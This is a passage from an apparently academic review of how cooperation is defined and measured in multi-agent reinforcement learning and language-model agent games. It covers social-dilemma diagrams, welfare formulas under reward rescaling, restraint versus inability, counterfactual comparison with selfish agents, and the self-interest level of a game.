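Other suites standardise interfaces or reference points rather than the measure of cooperation. *Coopetition-Gym v1* gives its twenty environments a common programming interface and supplies game-theoretic solutions as references. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares the agents in each of five games with published results for people. In its public goods game, for example, one human benchmark is that players first contribute about half of what they have. Agents that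 contribute more than this could match the benchmark better by giving less, so the comparison measures resemblance to people rather than cooperativeness.

Researchers have also come close to agreeing on how to check that an environment is a social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues, *SocialJax* and *OpenSocialJax* all use a Schelling diagram, which plots the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors against the number of other agents that cooperate. This definition of a dilemma has spread from one suite to the next, but each team creates its cooperators differently. Hughes and colleagues altered the environment, *SocialJax* used agents trained on a common reward, and *OpenSocialJax* gave language models different instructions.

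### When the rules label the moves

The problem looks much smaller in games whose rules define which move is cooperative. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) studies a donation game, in which a donor can give up 1 unit of payoff to give a recipient 5. It defines cooperativeness as the probability that the donor cooperates in a randomly chosen interaction. Anyone who studies the same game can compute the same measure. *CoopEval* (2026) likewise tests language-model agents in small games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where researchers don't have to infer cooperation from agents' movements around a map.

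But a label doesn't capture everything people care about. Smit and Santos divide 50 agents into a majority of 45 and a minority of 5. Suppose members of the majority donate only to each other and members of the minority never donate. The donor and recipient both belong to the majority in about 81% of interactions, so cooperativeness is about 80% after allowing for occasional mistakes, even though the minority receives nothing. Smit and Santos therefore also report fairness, the ratio of the worse-off group's average payoff to the better-off group's, which is 0 in this example.

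The label can also conflict with the norm that makes cooperation stable. Under stern judging, one of the most successful norms in the experiments, an agent keeps a good reputation by refusing to help agents with bad ones. Every such refusal lowers cooperativeness, even though the threat of refusal gives agents a reason to donate.

### Practical reasons for the habit

Du and colleagues document the habit without investigating its causes, so any explanation has to be inferred from how papers use their metrics. The simplest explanation is that task counts are easy to collect and understand. A simulator already has to register when an agent cleans a tile or picks up a coin, and readers can picture 100 cleaned tiles more easily than a sustainability score of 525.

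Authors also need their own metrics to show that their mechanism works as intended. If a gifting method raises the group's return but the agents hardly ever send gifts, something else probably caused the improvement. Such metrics can also separate unwillingness from incompetence. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gives language-model agents tasks that require information held by other agents, who lose nothing by sharing it. It reports the share of requests that receive a truthful reply, which bears on willingness to help. It also reports how often agents finish a task once they have all the information they need, which depends only on competence.

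Even these indicators need interpretation. The same paper counts messages per completed task and notes that a low number can mean either efficient communication or too little of it.

Authors can also choose their metrics after designing the method, when they know what it is likely to improve. Hughes and colleagues had a good reason to plot sustainability for Harvest and cleaning for Clean-up, since late rewards mean different things in the two games. But readers usually can't tell whether authors chose a metric to suit the game or the results.

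Finally, no organisation maintains a set of agreed definitions, so authors are free to modify the ones they borrow, and the same division of rewards can get different scores. Suppose two agents earn 300 and 100 points. Perolat and colleagues' formula gives an equality of 0.75, and the corrected version in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* gives 0.5. If the two agents stood for two groups, Smit and Santos' fairness ratio would be 0.33. The ordinary Gini coefficient would be 0.25, with lower numbers meaning more equality.

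### The case for a common set, and for keeping the counts

Common metrics would help readers compare methods tested by different teams, but the teams would also need to use exactly the same environment, as Eccles and colleagues' rebuilt Coin Game showed.

Common metrics would also make it easier to notice when authors had picked a favourable one. Suppose a method has no effect on cooperation, and researchers test it with five independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of showing a spurious improvement. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. With ten metrics it is 40%. Real metrics tend to be correlated, which lowers this chance, but a reader who sees only the successful metric can't judge how high it was. If every paper had to report the same set, readers would notice a missing or unimpressive number.

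The third benefit is that evidence accumulates across papers. If ten papers reported the same quantity instead of ten different counts, a reviewer could estimate how large a method's effect usually is and in which kinds of game it disappears.

The main risk is that researchers would apply a common metric where it makes little sense, as they do when they use S in games with no resource to exhaust. They might also design methods to score well on the common set and neglect whatever it leaves out. Neither risk is unique to common metrics, since a count tailored to one game can also be misleading there, but a flawed standard would affect many papers at once.

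Environment-specific counts remain useful alongside a common set of metrics because they help explain its results. In *SocialJax*'s Clean Up, agents that exchanged part of their rewards earned a return of 1,780, while agents trained on a common reward earned 970. The two groups cleaned almost the same number of tiles, 107 and 110, which suggests that the difference in return came from how the agents harvested or timed their work, not from how much they cleaned. *Beyond Task Performance* makes a similar case for its own metrics, which track how teams of scouts and foragers depend on each other, but acknowledges that some of them may not carry over directly to teams with a more complex structure.

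Finding a common replacement for these counts is harder than agreeing on a formula for equality. Cleaning a tile and eating a blue mushroom both contribute to the group, so a general measure of contribution would have to put them on one scale. The mushroom is worth 3 points to the other agents, but the value of a clean tile depends on how dirty the rest of the river is and whether anyone is in the orchard to eat the apples.

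## Why is cooperativeness hard to define without reference to a task?

The rules of one game specify how much a blue mushroom is worth to the other agents, but a measure meant for any environment can't rely on such knowledge. The rules of a Markov game don't specify which behaviour is cooperative, what unit to use when comparing different agents' rewards, or whose interests count. Researchers usually fill these gaps from their understanding of the particular game.

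### Finding the cooperators

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a move named "cooperate". In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes an agent from the game for a while after two hits. None of these moves is named "cooperate", so Leibo and colleagues labeled trained policies, rather than moves, as cooperative or defecting.

The researchers first chose a behaviour to measure, which in Gathering was how often an agent fired its beam while both agents were in play. In principle, policies below one threshold count as cooperative and those above a second, higher threshold as defecting, but in practice the researchers obtained the two sets by training agents under different conditions. Agents trained where apples reappeared quickly and tagged agents soon returned fired little, and these served as the cooperators. The defectors learned to fire often in games where apples were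 scarce and tagged agents stayed out for longer.

The researchers then paired the policies in every combination and averaged their returns over many episodes to get an empirical payoff matrix, which reduces the whole game to a single choice between two trained policies. Suppose that two cooperators average 30 apples each and two defectors 20 each, but when a defector is paired with a cooperator, the defector gets 40 and the cooperator gets 10. These numbers satisfy the inequalities of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of the Gathering games that were social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each of two defectors did better than a cooperator facing a defector because the defectors took turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples.

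This procedure requires someone to know already which behaviour matters. For Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves hunt a prey, Leibo and colleagues had to replace beam use with the number of wolves near the prey when it was captured. Policies between the two thresholds get no label. The payoff matrix is a partial check, since policies wrongly labelled as cooperative might not do better together. But agents trained amid scarcity may differ from the others in more than their use of the beam, and the matrix can't show which difference produced the payoffs. The matrix also doesn't distinguish between ways of cooperating. Some wolves in Wolfpack met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

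Two later papers, *SocialJax* and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, still define a social dilemma by two separate sets of policies. In its experiments, however, the second paper treats agents as fully cooperative if their collective reward matches that of agents trained on the group's total reward. This avoids labelling any behaviour, but the standard depends on how well those agents were trained. The paper warns that a shared reward can produce "lazy" agents, which would set the standard too low.

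Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same standard as Lerer and Peysakhovich, the sum of both players' payoffs, which needs no labels. A pair of policies is cooperative if it maximises the expected value of this sum, with later rewards discounted:

$$(\pi_1^C, \pi_2^C) \in \arg\max_{\pi_1, \pi_2} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(r_{1,t} + r_{2,t}\right)\right]$$

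A single policy is cooperative if it can achieve the highest possible total payoff with some partner's policy. In the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both pass this test. Constant defection fails because no partner can bring the total above 5 points per round, when 6 are possible. But the definition doesn't allow for degrees, so an agent that cooperates for 99 rounds and always defects in the last counts as no more cooperative than one that defects throughout.

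The definition can also count free-riders as cooperative. If the best pair in a two-player Clean-up consists of one cleaner and one harvester, an agent that only harvests counts as cooperative even when its partner doesn't clean. Nguyen and colleagues' training method still needs labels, since it assumes that after each game both agents can observe whether the other's policy was cooperative.

Cooperativeness is easier to define when moves are labelled as cooperation or defection, but it is still difficult. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) predicts when simple learning agents will end up cooperating, and compares three criteria for labelling the result: whether mutual cooperation dominates the record, whether it does so after a normalisation, and whether mutual defection dominates. The prediction's accuracy depended on the criterion, and the paper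 concludes that the prediction marks the end of defection-dominated play better than the start of full cooperation. The criteria can disagree about a pair that takes turns defecting. Its members never both cooperate or both defect in the same round, so the pair meets neither the test for mutual cooperation nor the test for mutual defection.

Researchers can make their labels reproducible by publishing the behaviour they measured, the thresholds they used and the trained policies. Others can then place a new agent among the same cooperators and defectors, although each new game will need its own set of these agents.

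### What a zap means

In Gathering, how often an agent fires its beam is a reasonable measure of aggression. Hitting another agent earns nothing, and the apples regrow no matter how many are eaten, so the only motive for firing is to take apples that the rival would have eaten. In Harvest, the same action can protect the orchard. Some of the agents that Hughes and colleagues trained to dislike inequality used their beams to fine agents that overharvested. A reader who knows only that an agent fired 20 times can't tell whether it was taking apples from a rival or punishing overharvesting.

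Evolutionary biologists have had the same difficulty with punishment in animals and people. In *Social semantics*, a review of their field's terminology, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) distinguish several reasons why punishment might evolve. It is selfish if it benefits the punisher by making its group more cooperative, altruistic if it harms the punisher but makes the target more likely to cooperate with the punisher's relatives, and spiteful if it harms both parties and weakens a competitor of those relatives. They therefore object to calling punishment "altruistic" before analysing the particular case. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities (High Priority)*, likewise gives punitiveness as an example of a propensity that can promote either cooperation or conflict, depending on the context.

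Researchers can interpret a zap by looking at what provoked it and what it led to. An agent enforcing a rule against overharvesting should fire more often at co-players that strip the orchard than at those that leave some apples to regrow, whereas a bully should fire at whoever is closest to the food. A researcher could distinguish the two by testing the agent with two scripted co-players that differ only in their restraint. The researcher can measure the consequences by comparing the group's returns with the beam enabled and disabled. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, a fine takes 51 points from the group, so it makes up for that loss only if it leads to at least 51 more apples being eaten later.

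Judging an action by its motive can give a different answer from judging it by its effect. In Perolat and colleagues' study, agents tagged their rivals in order to eat more, which is aggression judged by motive, but the tagging also conserved the resource by letting the orchard recover. Consistently punishing the same behavior isn't proof of cooperation either, since an agent could reliably punish anyone who cleaned the river. Counting punishments can also miss a successful threat, because agents that expect a fine for overharvesting may never incur one.

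### Rewards without a common unit

Suppose two agents can reach outcome A, which gives each of them 4 points, or outcome B, which gives the first agent 6 and the second 1. A has the higher total. If a programmer triples all of the first agent's rewards, B has the higher total, even though no incentive has changed. The first agent still prefers B to A and would accept the same gambles as before.

| Rewards | Outcome A | Outcome B | Higher total | Higher product |
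|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 and 4 | 6 and 1 | A (8 against 7) | A (16 against 6) |
| First agent's rewards tripled | 12 and 4 | 18 and 1 | B (19 against 16) | A (48 against 18) |

The same change can alter which behaviour counts as cooperative. Tripling the first player's payoffs in the running Prisoner's Dilemma gives the players 9 and 3 when both cooperate, a total of 12, and 15 and 0 when the first defects and the second cooperates. Under Nguyen and colleagues' definition, the cooperative pair would then be one in which the first player always defects and the second always cooperates. The game would also stop being a social dilemma under the definition in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, which requires the total payoff to rise whenever an agent switches from defecting to cooperating. The inequalities of Leibo and colleagues would still hold because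 they compare each agent's payoffs only with that agent's other payoffs.

Economists have long disagreed about whether utility can be compared between people. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could show that one person gained more satisfaction than another, so such comparisons were value judgements, not science. John Harsanyi replied in the 1950s that people make these comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position, and he defended adding up utilities on that basis. Robbins's objection applies with more force to learning agents. Others can at least guess at a person's feelings, but an agent's reward is a number whose size a programmer chose.

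The standard theory of choice under risk, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, doesn't provide a common unit for different agents' utilities. An agent's utilities are inferred from its choices between gambles, and multiplying them by a positive number or adding a constant leaves those choices unchanged. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, show how such rescaling affects the price of anarchy, which is the best welfare a group could achieve divided by its welfare in the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In their two-player example, tripling one player's payoffs doesn't change the equilibrium but raises the price of anarchy from 1.5 to 1.625.

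Which welfare formula is legitimate therefore depends on what one is willing to compare. If a point is worth the same to every agent, adding up their gains is acceptable, even if their zero points differ. If neither the units nor the zero points are comparable, Shilov and colleagues show that, under some mild conditions, the remaining option is a product of the agents' gains over a baseline:

$$W = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \left(u_i - u_i^0\right)^{p_i}$$

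Here $u_i$ is agent i's utility, $u_i^0$ is its utility in the baseline outcome, and the weights $p_i$ are positive and add up to 1. With equal weights, W is the geometric mean of the gains, known as Nash welfare. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places it between adding up utilities and considering only the worst-off agent. Tripling one agent's gains multiplies W by the same factor in every outcome, so the ranking of outcomes never changes, as the last column of the table shows.

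The product makes the choice of baseline more important. In the table, both agents start from 0. If they would instead get 3 and −2 without an agreement, their gains are 1 and 6 in outcome A and 3 and 3 in outcome B. The products are then 6 and 9, so B ranks higher. The product is also zero whenever one agent gains nothing, however much the others gain. With a baseline of zero, the effective Clean-up groups of Jaques and colleagues, in which at least one agent earned nothing, would score the same as a group that collected no apples.

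Another common normalisation sets each agent's worst possible return to 0 and its best to 1. If the first agent's returns can range from 0 to 6 and the second's from 0 to 4, outcome A becomes 0.67 and 1, and outcome B becomes 1 and 0.25. A has the higher total, and tripling an agent's rewards no longer changes the ranking. But the ranking now depends on outcomes that never happen. If the second agent could have earned 40, its scores shrink to 0.1 in A and 0.025 in B, and B has the higher total.

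Most benchmarks avoid the problem by stipulating that, for example, an apple is worth 1 point to every agent and that these points are equal. That is reasonable when the agents have the same abilities and opportunities. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) explains that if a bargaining game is symmetric and the agents can use a fair random device, every impartial welfare function recommends the same solution. In asymmetric games, reasonable welfare functions can recommend different solutions, so two agents might each pursue a defensible idea of a good joint outcome and still fail to agree. A metric based on one agent's welfare function would then count the failure against the other agent.

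### Restraint or inability

An agent may seem cooperative only because it lacks the skill to defect. Leibo and colleagues trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, and those with larger networks defected more in the game Gathering but less in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute this to defection being harder in Gathering and cooperation being harder in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while paying little attention to its rival, but to tag the rival it has to hit a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simple, while hunting together requires the wolves to coordinate. All of these agents learned only from their own rewards, so the ones with smaller networks weren't kinder in Gathering or more selfish in Wolfpack.

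More patient agents can also look less cooperative in one game and more cooperative in another. Patience here depends on the discount factor, which researchers set before training and which determines how much later rewards count. In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to the future tagged more, probably because removing a rival brings apples only later. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) analyses an endless repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example. If the discount factor is 0.6, so that each round counts for 0.6 as much as the one before, the best response to tit-for-tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. Alternating yields 5/(1 − 0.6²) ≈ 7.8 points, compared with 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 for cooperating every time. Once the discount factor exceeds 2/3, steady cooperation is better.

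Cooperation in this game also depends on memory. The same paper points out that policies that can't use earlier rounds can sustain only mutual defection, whereas a single bit of memory is enough for tit-for-tat. Two agents without that bit would look selfish even if they valued the future highly.

The obvious remedy is to test capability separately from propensity, a distinction the Cooperative AI Foundation also makes. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* uses its training procedure to separate the two. In Commons Harvest, each run began with one agent and added others until there were seven. A lone agent achieved the highest total reward, and groups of two to four still did well in all five runs, but groups of five to seven depleted the apples. The agents had already learned to manage the orchard under easier conditions, so they are unlikely to have failed because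 they didn't know how apples grow. Crowding may have made coordination harder, but the paper's main explanation is incentives, since each agent in a larger group bears a smaller share of the damage it does. For Clean Up, the researchers started from a policy that had already learned to clean and harvest, because agents trained from scratch may never discover that cleaning is useful.

To show that a peaceful agent is exercising restraint, a researcher must check whether it could do harm if it had a reason to. One could reward a copy of the agent for every successful tag. If the copy tags well at once, the original was probably holding back. If the copy needs long training, the original may have lacked the skill, which the copy then learned. The check must cover the specific skill, since an agent that is good at collecting apples may still be unable to tag a rival.

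### Whose good counts

Even perfectly skilled agents with comparable rewards can cooperate at someone else's expense. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 4 per unit, and each must charge either 6 or 9. Of 100 customers, 60 would pay up to 10 and the other 40 up to 7. Each customer buys one unit from the cheaper seller if the price is within their limit, and the sellers split the customers equally if they charge the same price. A customer's gain is the most they would have paid minus the price they paid.

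| Prices | Sellers' profits | Customers' total gain | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 9 | 150 and 150 | 60 | 360 |
| One charges 6 and the other 9 | 200 and 0 | 280 | 480 |
| Both charge 6 | 100 and 100 | 280 | 480 |

The sellers' profits form a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which keeping the price at 9 is cooperation and undercutting is defection. If two learning agents settled on 9, the group's total return and equality would both be at their maximum, but the agents would be running a cartel. The cartel gains the sellers 100 in total and costs the customers 220, partly because 40 people no longer buy the product. None of the outcome measures would include this harm, because the customers are part of the environment and receive no rewards.

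Biologists have also disagreed about the choice of reference group. West and colleagues consider pairs in which an individual can give up some fitness to produce three times as much, which the pair then shares equally. If both start with a fitness of 1 and only one gives up 0.2, the pair shares 0.6, so the cooperator ends with 1.1 and its partner with 1.3. Some researchers call this behaviour "weakly altruistic" because the cooperator does worse than its partner. But it does better than the 1 it would have had if neither had cooperated. West and colleagues regard the behaviour as serving the cooperator's own interest, since natural selection depends on how an individual does in the whole breeding population, not only among its immediate companions.

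The practical answer is to name the group being measured and, where possible, to define a reward for outsiders even if they take no actions. A study of the two sellers could then report 300 for the sellers and 60 for the customers, instead of a single figure. No formula can determine how far the list of affected parties should extend, though the choice is easier for a cartel's customers than for people who will use a fishery in 50 years.

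### Rival definitions

West and colleagues define cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that evolved at least partly because of that benefit. The second condition excludes accidental help. Elephant dung is useful to dung beetles, but elephants don't produce it for that reason. Cooperation is altruism if it leaves the individual worse off over its lifetime, and mutual benefit if it leaves the individual better off. Reciprocal altruism, biologists' usual name for taking turns to help, is therefore not altruism, because each helper is helped in return later.

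Training plays a similar role to natural selection for a learning agent, since it reinforces whatever has raised the agent's reward. The biologists' condition then becomes a question about why an agent learned a behaviour. The innovator that Eccles and colleagues trained cleaned the river only while its imitators made this worthwhile. It would count as cooperating, even though it was trained only on its own reward. A lone cleaner that learned to clean because it eats enough of the resulting apples itself is more like the elephant, since the benefit to others is a by-product. Counting cleaned tiles wouldn't distinguish the two, but one could retrain each agent among co-players that can't respond to cleaning and see whether it still learns to clean.

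Whether an act leaves an agent worse off also depends on the alternative. Externality Mushrooms, one of the games in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, has five agents. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points split equally among all five. Eating a green mushroom gives every agent 0.4 points, so it is a mutual benefit compared with eating nothing. But an agent that eats a green mushroom instead of a red one gets 0.6 points less, which looks like altruism.

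Game theory has its own informal idea, that a defector gains at the group's expense. Making this exact requires a baseline set of strategies, s, and a weight $\alpha_j$ for each player's payoff. If $P_j$ is player j's payoff and $s_{-i}$ stands for everyone's strategy except player i's, then action a is a defection by player i when both of these hold:

$$P_i(a, s_{-i}) > P_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

$$\sum_j \alpha_j P_j(a, s_{-i}) < \sum_j \alpha_j P_j(s_i, s_{-i})$$

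Cooperation then means keeping to the baseline when a player could defect. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, with equal weights and mutual cooperation as the baseline, switching to the "defect" action raises a player's payoff from 3 to 5 and lowers the total from 6 to 5, so it counts as defection under this definition. The definition also sensibly rules out defection in team games, where whatever helps one player helps all of them, and in games of pure conflict with equal weights, where the total never changes.

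Whether a move counts as a defection depends on the baseline. If the baseline is mutual defection, neither player can gain by changing its move, so two agents that always defect don't count as defecting. If the baseline is that one player cooperates while the other exploits it, retaliation counts as a defection, because it raises the victim's payoff from 0 to 1 but lowers the total from 5 to 2. Taking tit-for-tat as the baseline avoids this, because retaliation is then part of the expected behaviour. Self-interested behaviour is another possible baseline, but it has its own difficulties. The weights must also be adjusted for the units of each player's payoffs. If the first player's payoffs are tripled, its switch from mutual cooperation to defection raises the unweighted total from 12 to 15 and no longer counts as a defection, unless its weight is cut to a third.

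Someone who plans to deploy agents may want a narrower definition. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks researchers to distinguish cooperativeness from pure altruism, because few people would deploy an agent that anyone can exploit. An agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma is cooperative according to Nguyen and colleagues, and altruistic in the biologists' sense when it keeps helping a partner that always defects, but it would not meet the Foundation's narrower definition. These definitions describe different properties of the agent, so a better experiment wouldn't show which one is correct.

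### What a stated convention can settle

Researchers can settle the unit of reward, the reference group and the choice of definition by convention. They can agree that a point is worth the same to every agent, that the reference group includes the customers, or that cooperativeness requires resistance to exploitation. Anyone who rejects the convention can recalculate an outcome measure if the original paper gives each party's returns separately. A convention is harder to justify when the agents have very different roles, because the choice of welfare function may then determine which agent looks uncooperative.

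Conventions can't fix the problems with a general count of cooperative actions. Researchers could agree to call every zap aggressive, but a zap that punishes overharvesting would still be a different kind of act from one that attacks a rival. Nor would their agreement mean that an agent that has never learned to aim is showing restraint. In both cases, researchers need to know what caused the behavior, and a record of one group's play may not contain that information.

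These difficulties therefore rule out a formula that scores agents' cooperativeness in any Markov game from the record of play alone. A general procedure could still supply the missing information by experiment, for example by changing the co-players, disabling the beam or testing skills separately. Labels for policies fall between these two cases, because researchers can agree on a set of reference cooperators and defectors for each game but still have to understand the game well enough to train them.

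## Can cooperation be defined by comparison with self-interested behaviour?

An agent's record of play doesn't reveal why it acted as it did, but an experiment can test what would have happened if a purely self-interested agent had taken its place. If the other agents do better with the actual agent than they would have with the selfish one, the difference could count as cooperation. Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) propose a measure based on this comparison in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*. It defines cooperation in contrast to the outcome a self-interested actor would have produced in a similar situation, given the other agents' behaviour and within a chosen span of time and space. They applied it to a varied pool of behaviours in social dilemmas and predator-prey games.

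### Replacing an agent with a selfish one

To find out what a selfish agent would do, Barnett and colleagues reduce the game to a decision problem for a single agent. From each agent's perspective, as Du and colleagues point out, the other agents are part of the environment. If a researcher holds their policies fixed, the game becomes a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with only one agent. The probability that agent i's action $a_i$ leads from state s to state s′ is then:

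$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ is the probability that the others choose the actions $a_{-i}$ in state $s$, and P gives the transition probabilities of the original game. Averaging agent i's rewards over the others' actions in the same way completes the reduction. An ordinary planning or learning algorithm can then search for the policy that earns agent i the most reward. If the others remember earlier rounds, the state has to include what they remember, which for a tit-for-tat partner is agent i's previous move.

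The running Prisoner's Dilemma can illustrate the idea, using a simplified version of the paper's formula. An agent's score is its partner's return minus what the partner would have received if a selfish agent had taken the agent's place. In a single round with a cooperator, a selfish agent would defect, leaving the partner with 0. An agent that cooperates gives the partner 3, so it scores 3, but its own return is 2 lower than if it had defected. In a single round with a defector, a selfish agent would also defect, leaving the partner with 1. An agent that cooperates gives the partner 5, so it scores 4, and its own return is 1 lower.

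The table gives the scores for the 100-round game. The selfish agent plans for all 100 rounds, so with a tit-for-tat partner it cooperates until the last round and then defects.

| Agent being scored | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 3 | 400 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 300 | 3 | 4 |
| Always defects | 0 | −198 | 0 |

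The constant defector gets a negative score with a tit-for-tat partner because it harms the partner more than a selfish agent would. It also harms itself, earning 104 points where a selfish agent that planned ahead would earn 302.

The highest score goes to the agent that keeps cooperating with a defector. Using the total for both players instead of the partner's return doesn't change this. The unconditional cooperator would score 300 with a defector and 100 with another unconditional cooperator. Such a score is therefore closer to a measure of altruism than to the narrower property the Cooperative AI Foundation has in mind, which excludes agents that anyone can exploit. Tit-for-tat scores low with a defector because it resists exploitation, so a researcher would need to report a separate score for each partner, as with Lerer and Peysakhovich's three reciprocity scores.

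In larger groups, an agent's score also depends on how many others are doing the same work. Suppose four agents clean the river in Clean-up when three would be enough. If a selfish agent replaced one of them, apples would keep growing. Each cleaner's score would therefore reflect little more than the apples its replacement would have taken from the others, even though nobody would get any apples if all four stopped cleaning.

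### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters choose separately whether to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4 points. A hunter who goes after hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after stag alone gets nothing. If one hunter goes after stag, the selfish choice for the other is to hunt stag too, because 4 is more than 2. A measure that defines cooperation as a departure from selfish behaviour therefore gives two stag hunters a cooperation score of 0 each, although both gain by working together.

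This result fits the measure's purpose. According to the abstract of Barnett's dissertation in Princeton University's *Samuel Barnett FPO* (2024), the measure can help to distinguish genuine cooperation from cases in which the group does equally well with each agent acting only in its own interest. The zero is correct because the hunters have given no evidence that they would give up reward for each other. Someone who wants to know whether they would still work together if hares became more valuable needs this information.

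But a score of zero would not show that the hunters aren't cooperating. West and colleagues' definition of cooperation includes behaviour that benefits both parties, and people may also judge helpfulness differently from the way this score does. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue that whether one person helps another depends at least on the person's intention and the difference their action made. Hunting stag rather than hare makes a large difference to the partner, who gets 4 instead of 0. The score is zero only because the comparison is with a selfish agent, which would also have hunted stag.

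Two hare hunters also score 0, since the selfish reply to a hare hunter is to hunt hare. In any equilibrium, each agent is already doing what a selfish agent could do in its place, so everyone scores 0 unless an agent has several equally good replies. This is true whether the equilibrium is good or bad for the group, so a researcher would also need an outcome measure to tell the stag hunters from the hare hunters.

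The score also changes abruptly when a hunter is unsure what its partner will do. If the partner hunts stag with probability 0.49, hunting stag yields 1.96 points on average and hunting hare yields 2. A hunter who hunts stag anyway gives up 0.04 points and raises the partner's expected return by 1.96, so it scores 1.96. If the probability rises to 0.51, hunting stag becomes the selfish choice and the same action scores 0. Anyone using such scores as a benchmark would have to know the partner's policy very accurately in games of this kind.

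### Finding the selfish reply

Barnett and colleagues say their measure is simple to compute because it requires only solving the single-agent problem. A computer can solve this problem exactly in a small game. But in a game like Harvest, which has many possible arrangements of agents and apples, researchers would normally have to train a selfish agent for each group of co-players. Ten groups in each of nine environments would require 90 such agents, and repeating training runs to check the results would add more.

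Errors in this training would bias the scores. If the selfish agent never learned to harvest quickly, it would leave apples for others, and the agents under test would look less cooperative than they are. The opposite error is possible in Externality Mushrooms. Eating a green mushroom instead of a red one earns an agent 0.6 fewer points at first, but it makes more green mushrooms grow, and the agent later shares in the points when others eat them. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* found that eating green mushrooms is the best strategy even for purely selfish agents. Agents learned this only when training began with one agent and gradually added others. Those trained from scratch in the full group ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. If one of these served as the selfish agent, any agent that ate green mushrooms would appear to be sacrificing points.

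The mushrooms also show why the choice of horizon matters. Eating a green mushroom is a sacrifice over a few steps but in the agent's own interest over a whole episode. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, a horizon of one round would change only the middle column, because only the tit-for-tat partner reacts to what the agent does. A selfish agent that considered only the current round would defect every time, leaving a tit-for-tat partner with 99 points. With that partner, the two cooperative strategies would score 300 − 99 = 201 instead of 3, and the constant defector would score 0 instead of −198.

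Planning further ahead can make a selfish agent more or less cooperative. The simulated agents in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) give some weight to a partner's welfare and plan a set number of steps ahead. When an agent predicted strong reciprocity from its partner, deeper planning could greatly increase cooperation, because the agent expected to benefit from cooperating now. When it predicted weak or negative reciprocity, deeper planning could modestly reduce cooperation. Two researchers who chose different planning horizons could therefore compare the same agent with selfish agents that behave very differently.

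Even an exact solution may not determine what a selfish agent would do. The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* lose nothing by sharing information, so a selfish agent would be indifferent between sharing it and keeping it. If the researcher assumes that the selfish agent shares, an agent that shares scores 0. If the researcher assumes that it doesn't, the same agent gets credit for everything its partner gains. The scoring procedure needs a rule for such ties, which will matter most where agents lose nothing by helping.

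### How much reward agents would have to share

Self-interest can also be the starting point for measuring the game rather than the agents in it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask how much of their rewards the agents would have to give one another before selfish agents chose to cooperate. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With N agents, agent i ends up with:

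$$R_i' = sR^i + \frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R^j$$

The self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. A level close to 1 means that exchanging a small share is enough to make them prefer cooperation. The lowest possible level is $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of agents. At that level, each agent weights all agents' rewards equally and so in effect maximises the group's total.

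The level is easy to find for one round of the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. When the partner cooperates, an agent gets 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when s ≤ 0.6. When the partner defects, the agent gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when s ≤ 0.8. Both conditions hold when s ≤ 0.6. At exactly 0.6, an agent whose partner cooperates does equally well either way, so this level meets Willis and colleagues' condition that the best outcome for the group should become a dominant strategy only if ties are allowed. For both agents to strictly prefer cooperation, each must keep less than 0.6.

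These thresholds follow from the benefits and costs in the earlier illustration. In a two-player game, cooperating breaks even when s equals the partner's benefit divided by that benefit plus the agent's cost. The threshold is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6 with a cooperator and 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 with a defector. The counterfactual comparison describes what an agent did with a particular partner, while the self-interest level depends on the partner with which cooperating is hardest to justify.

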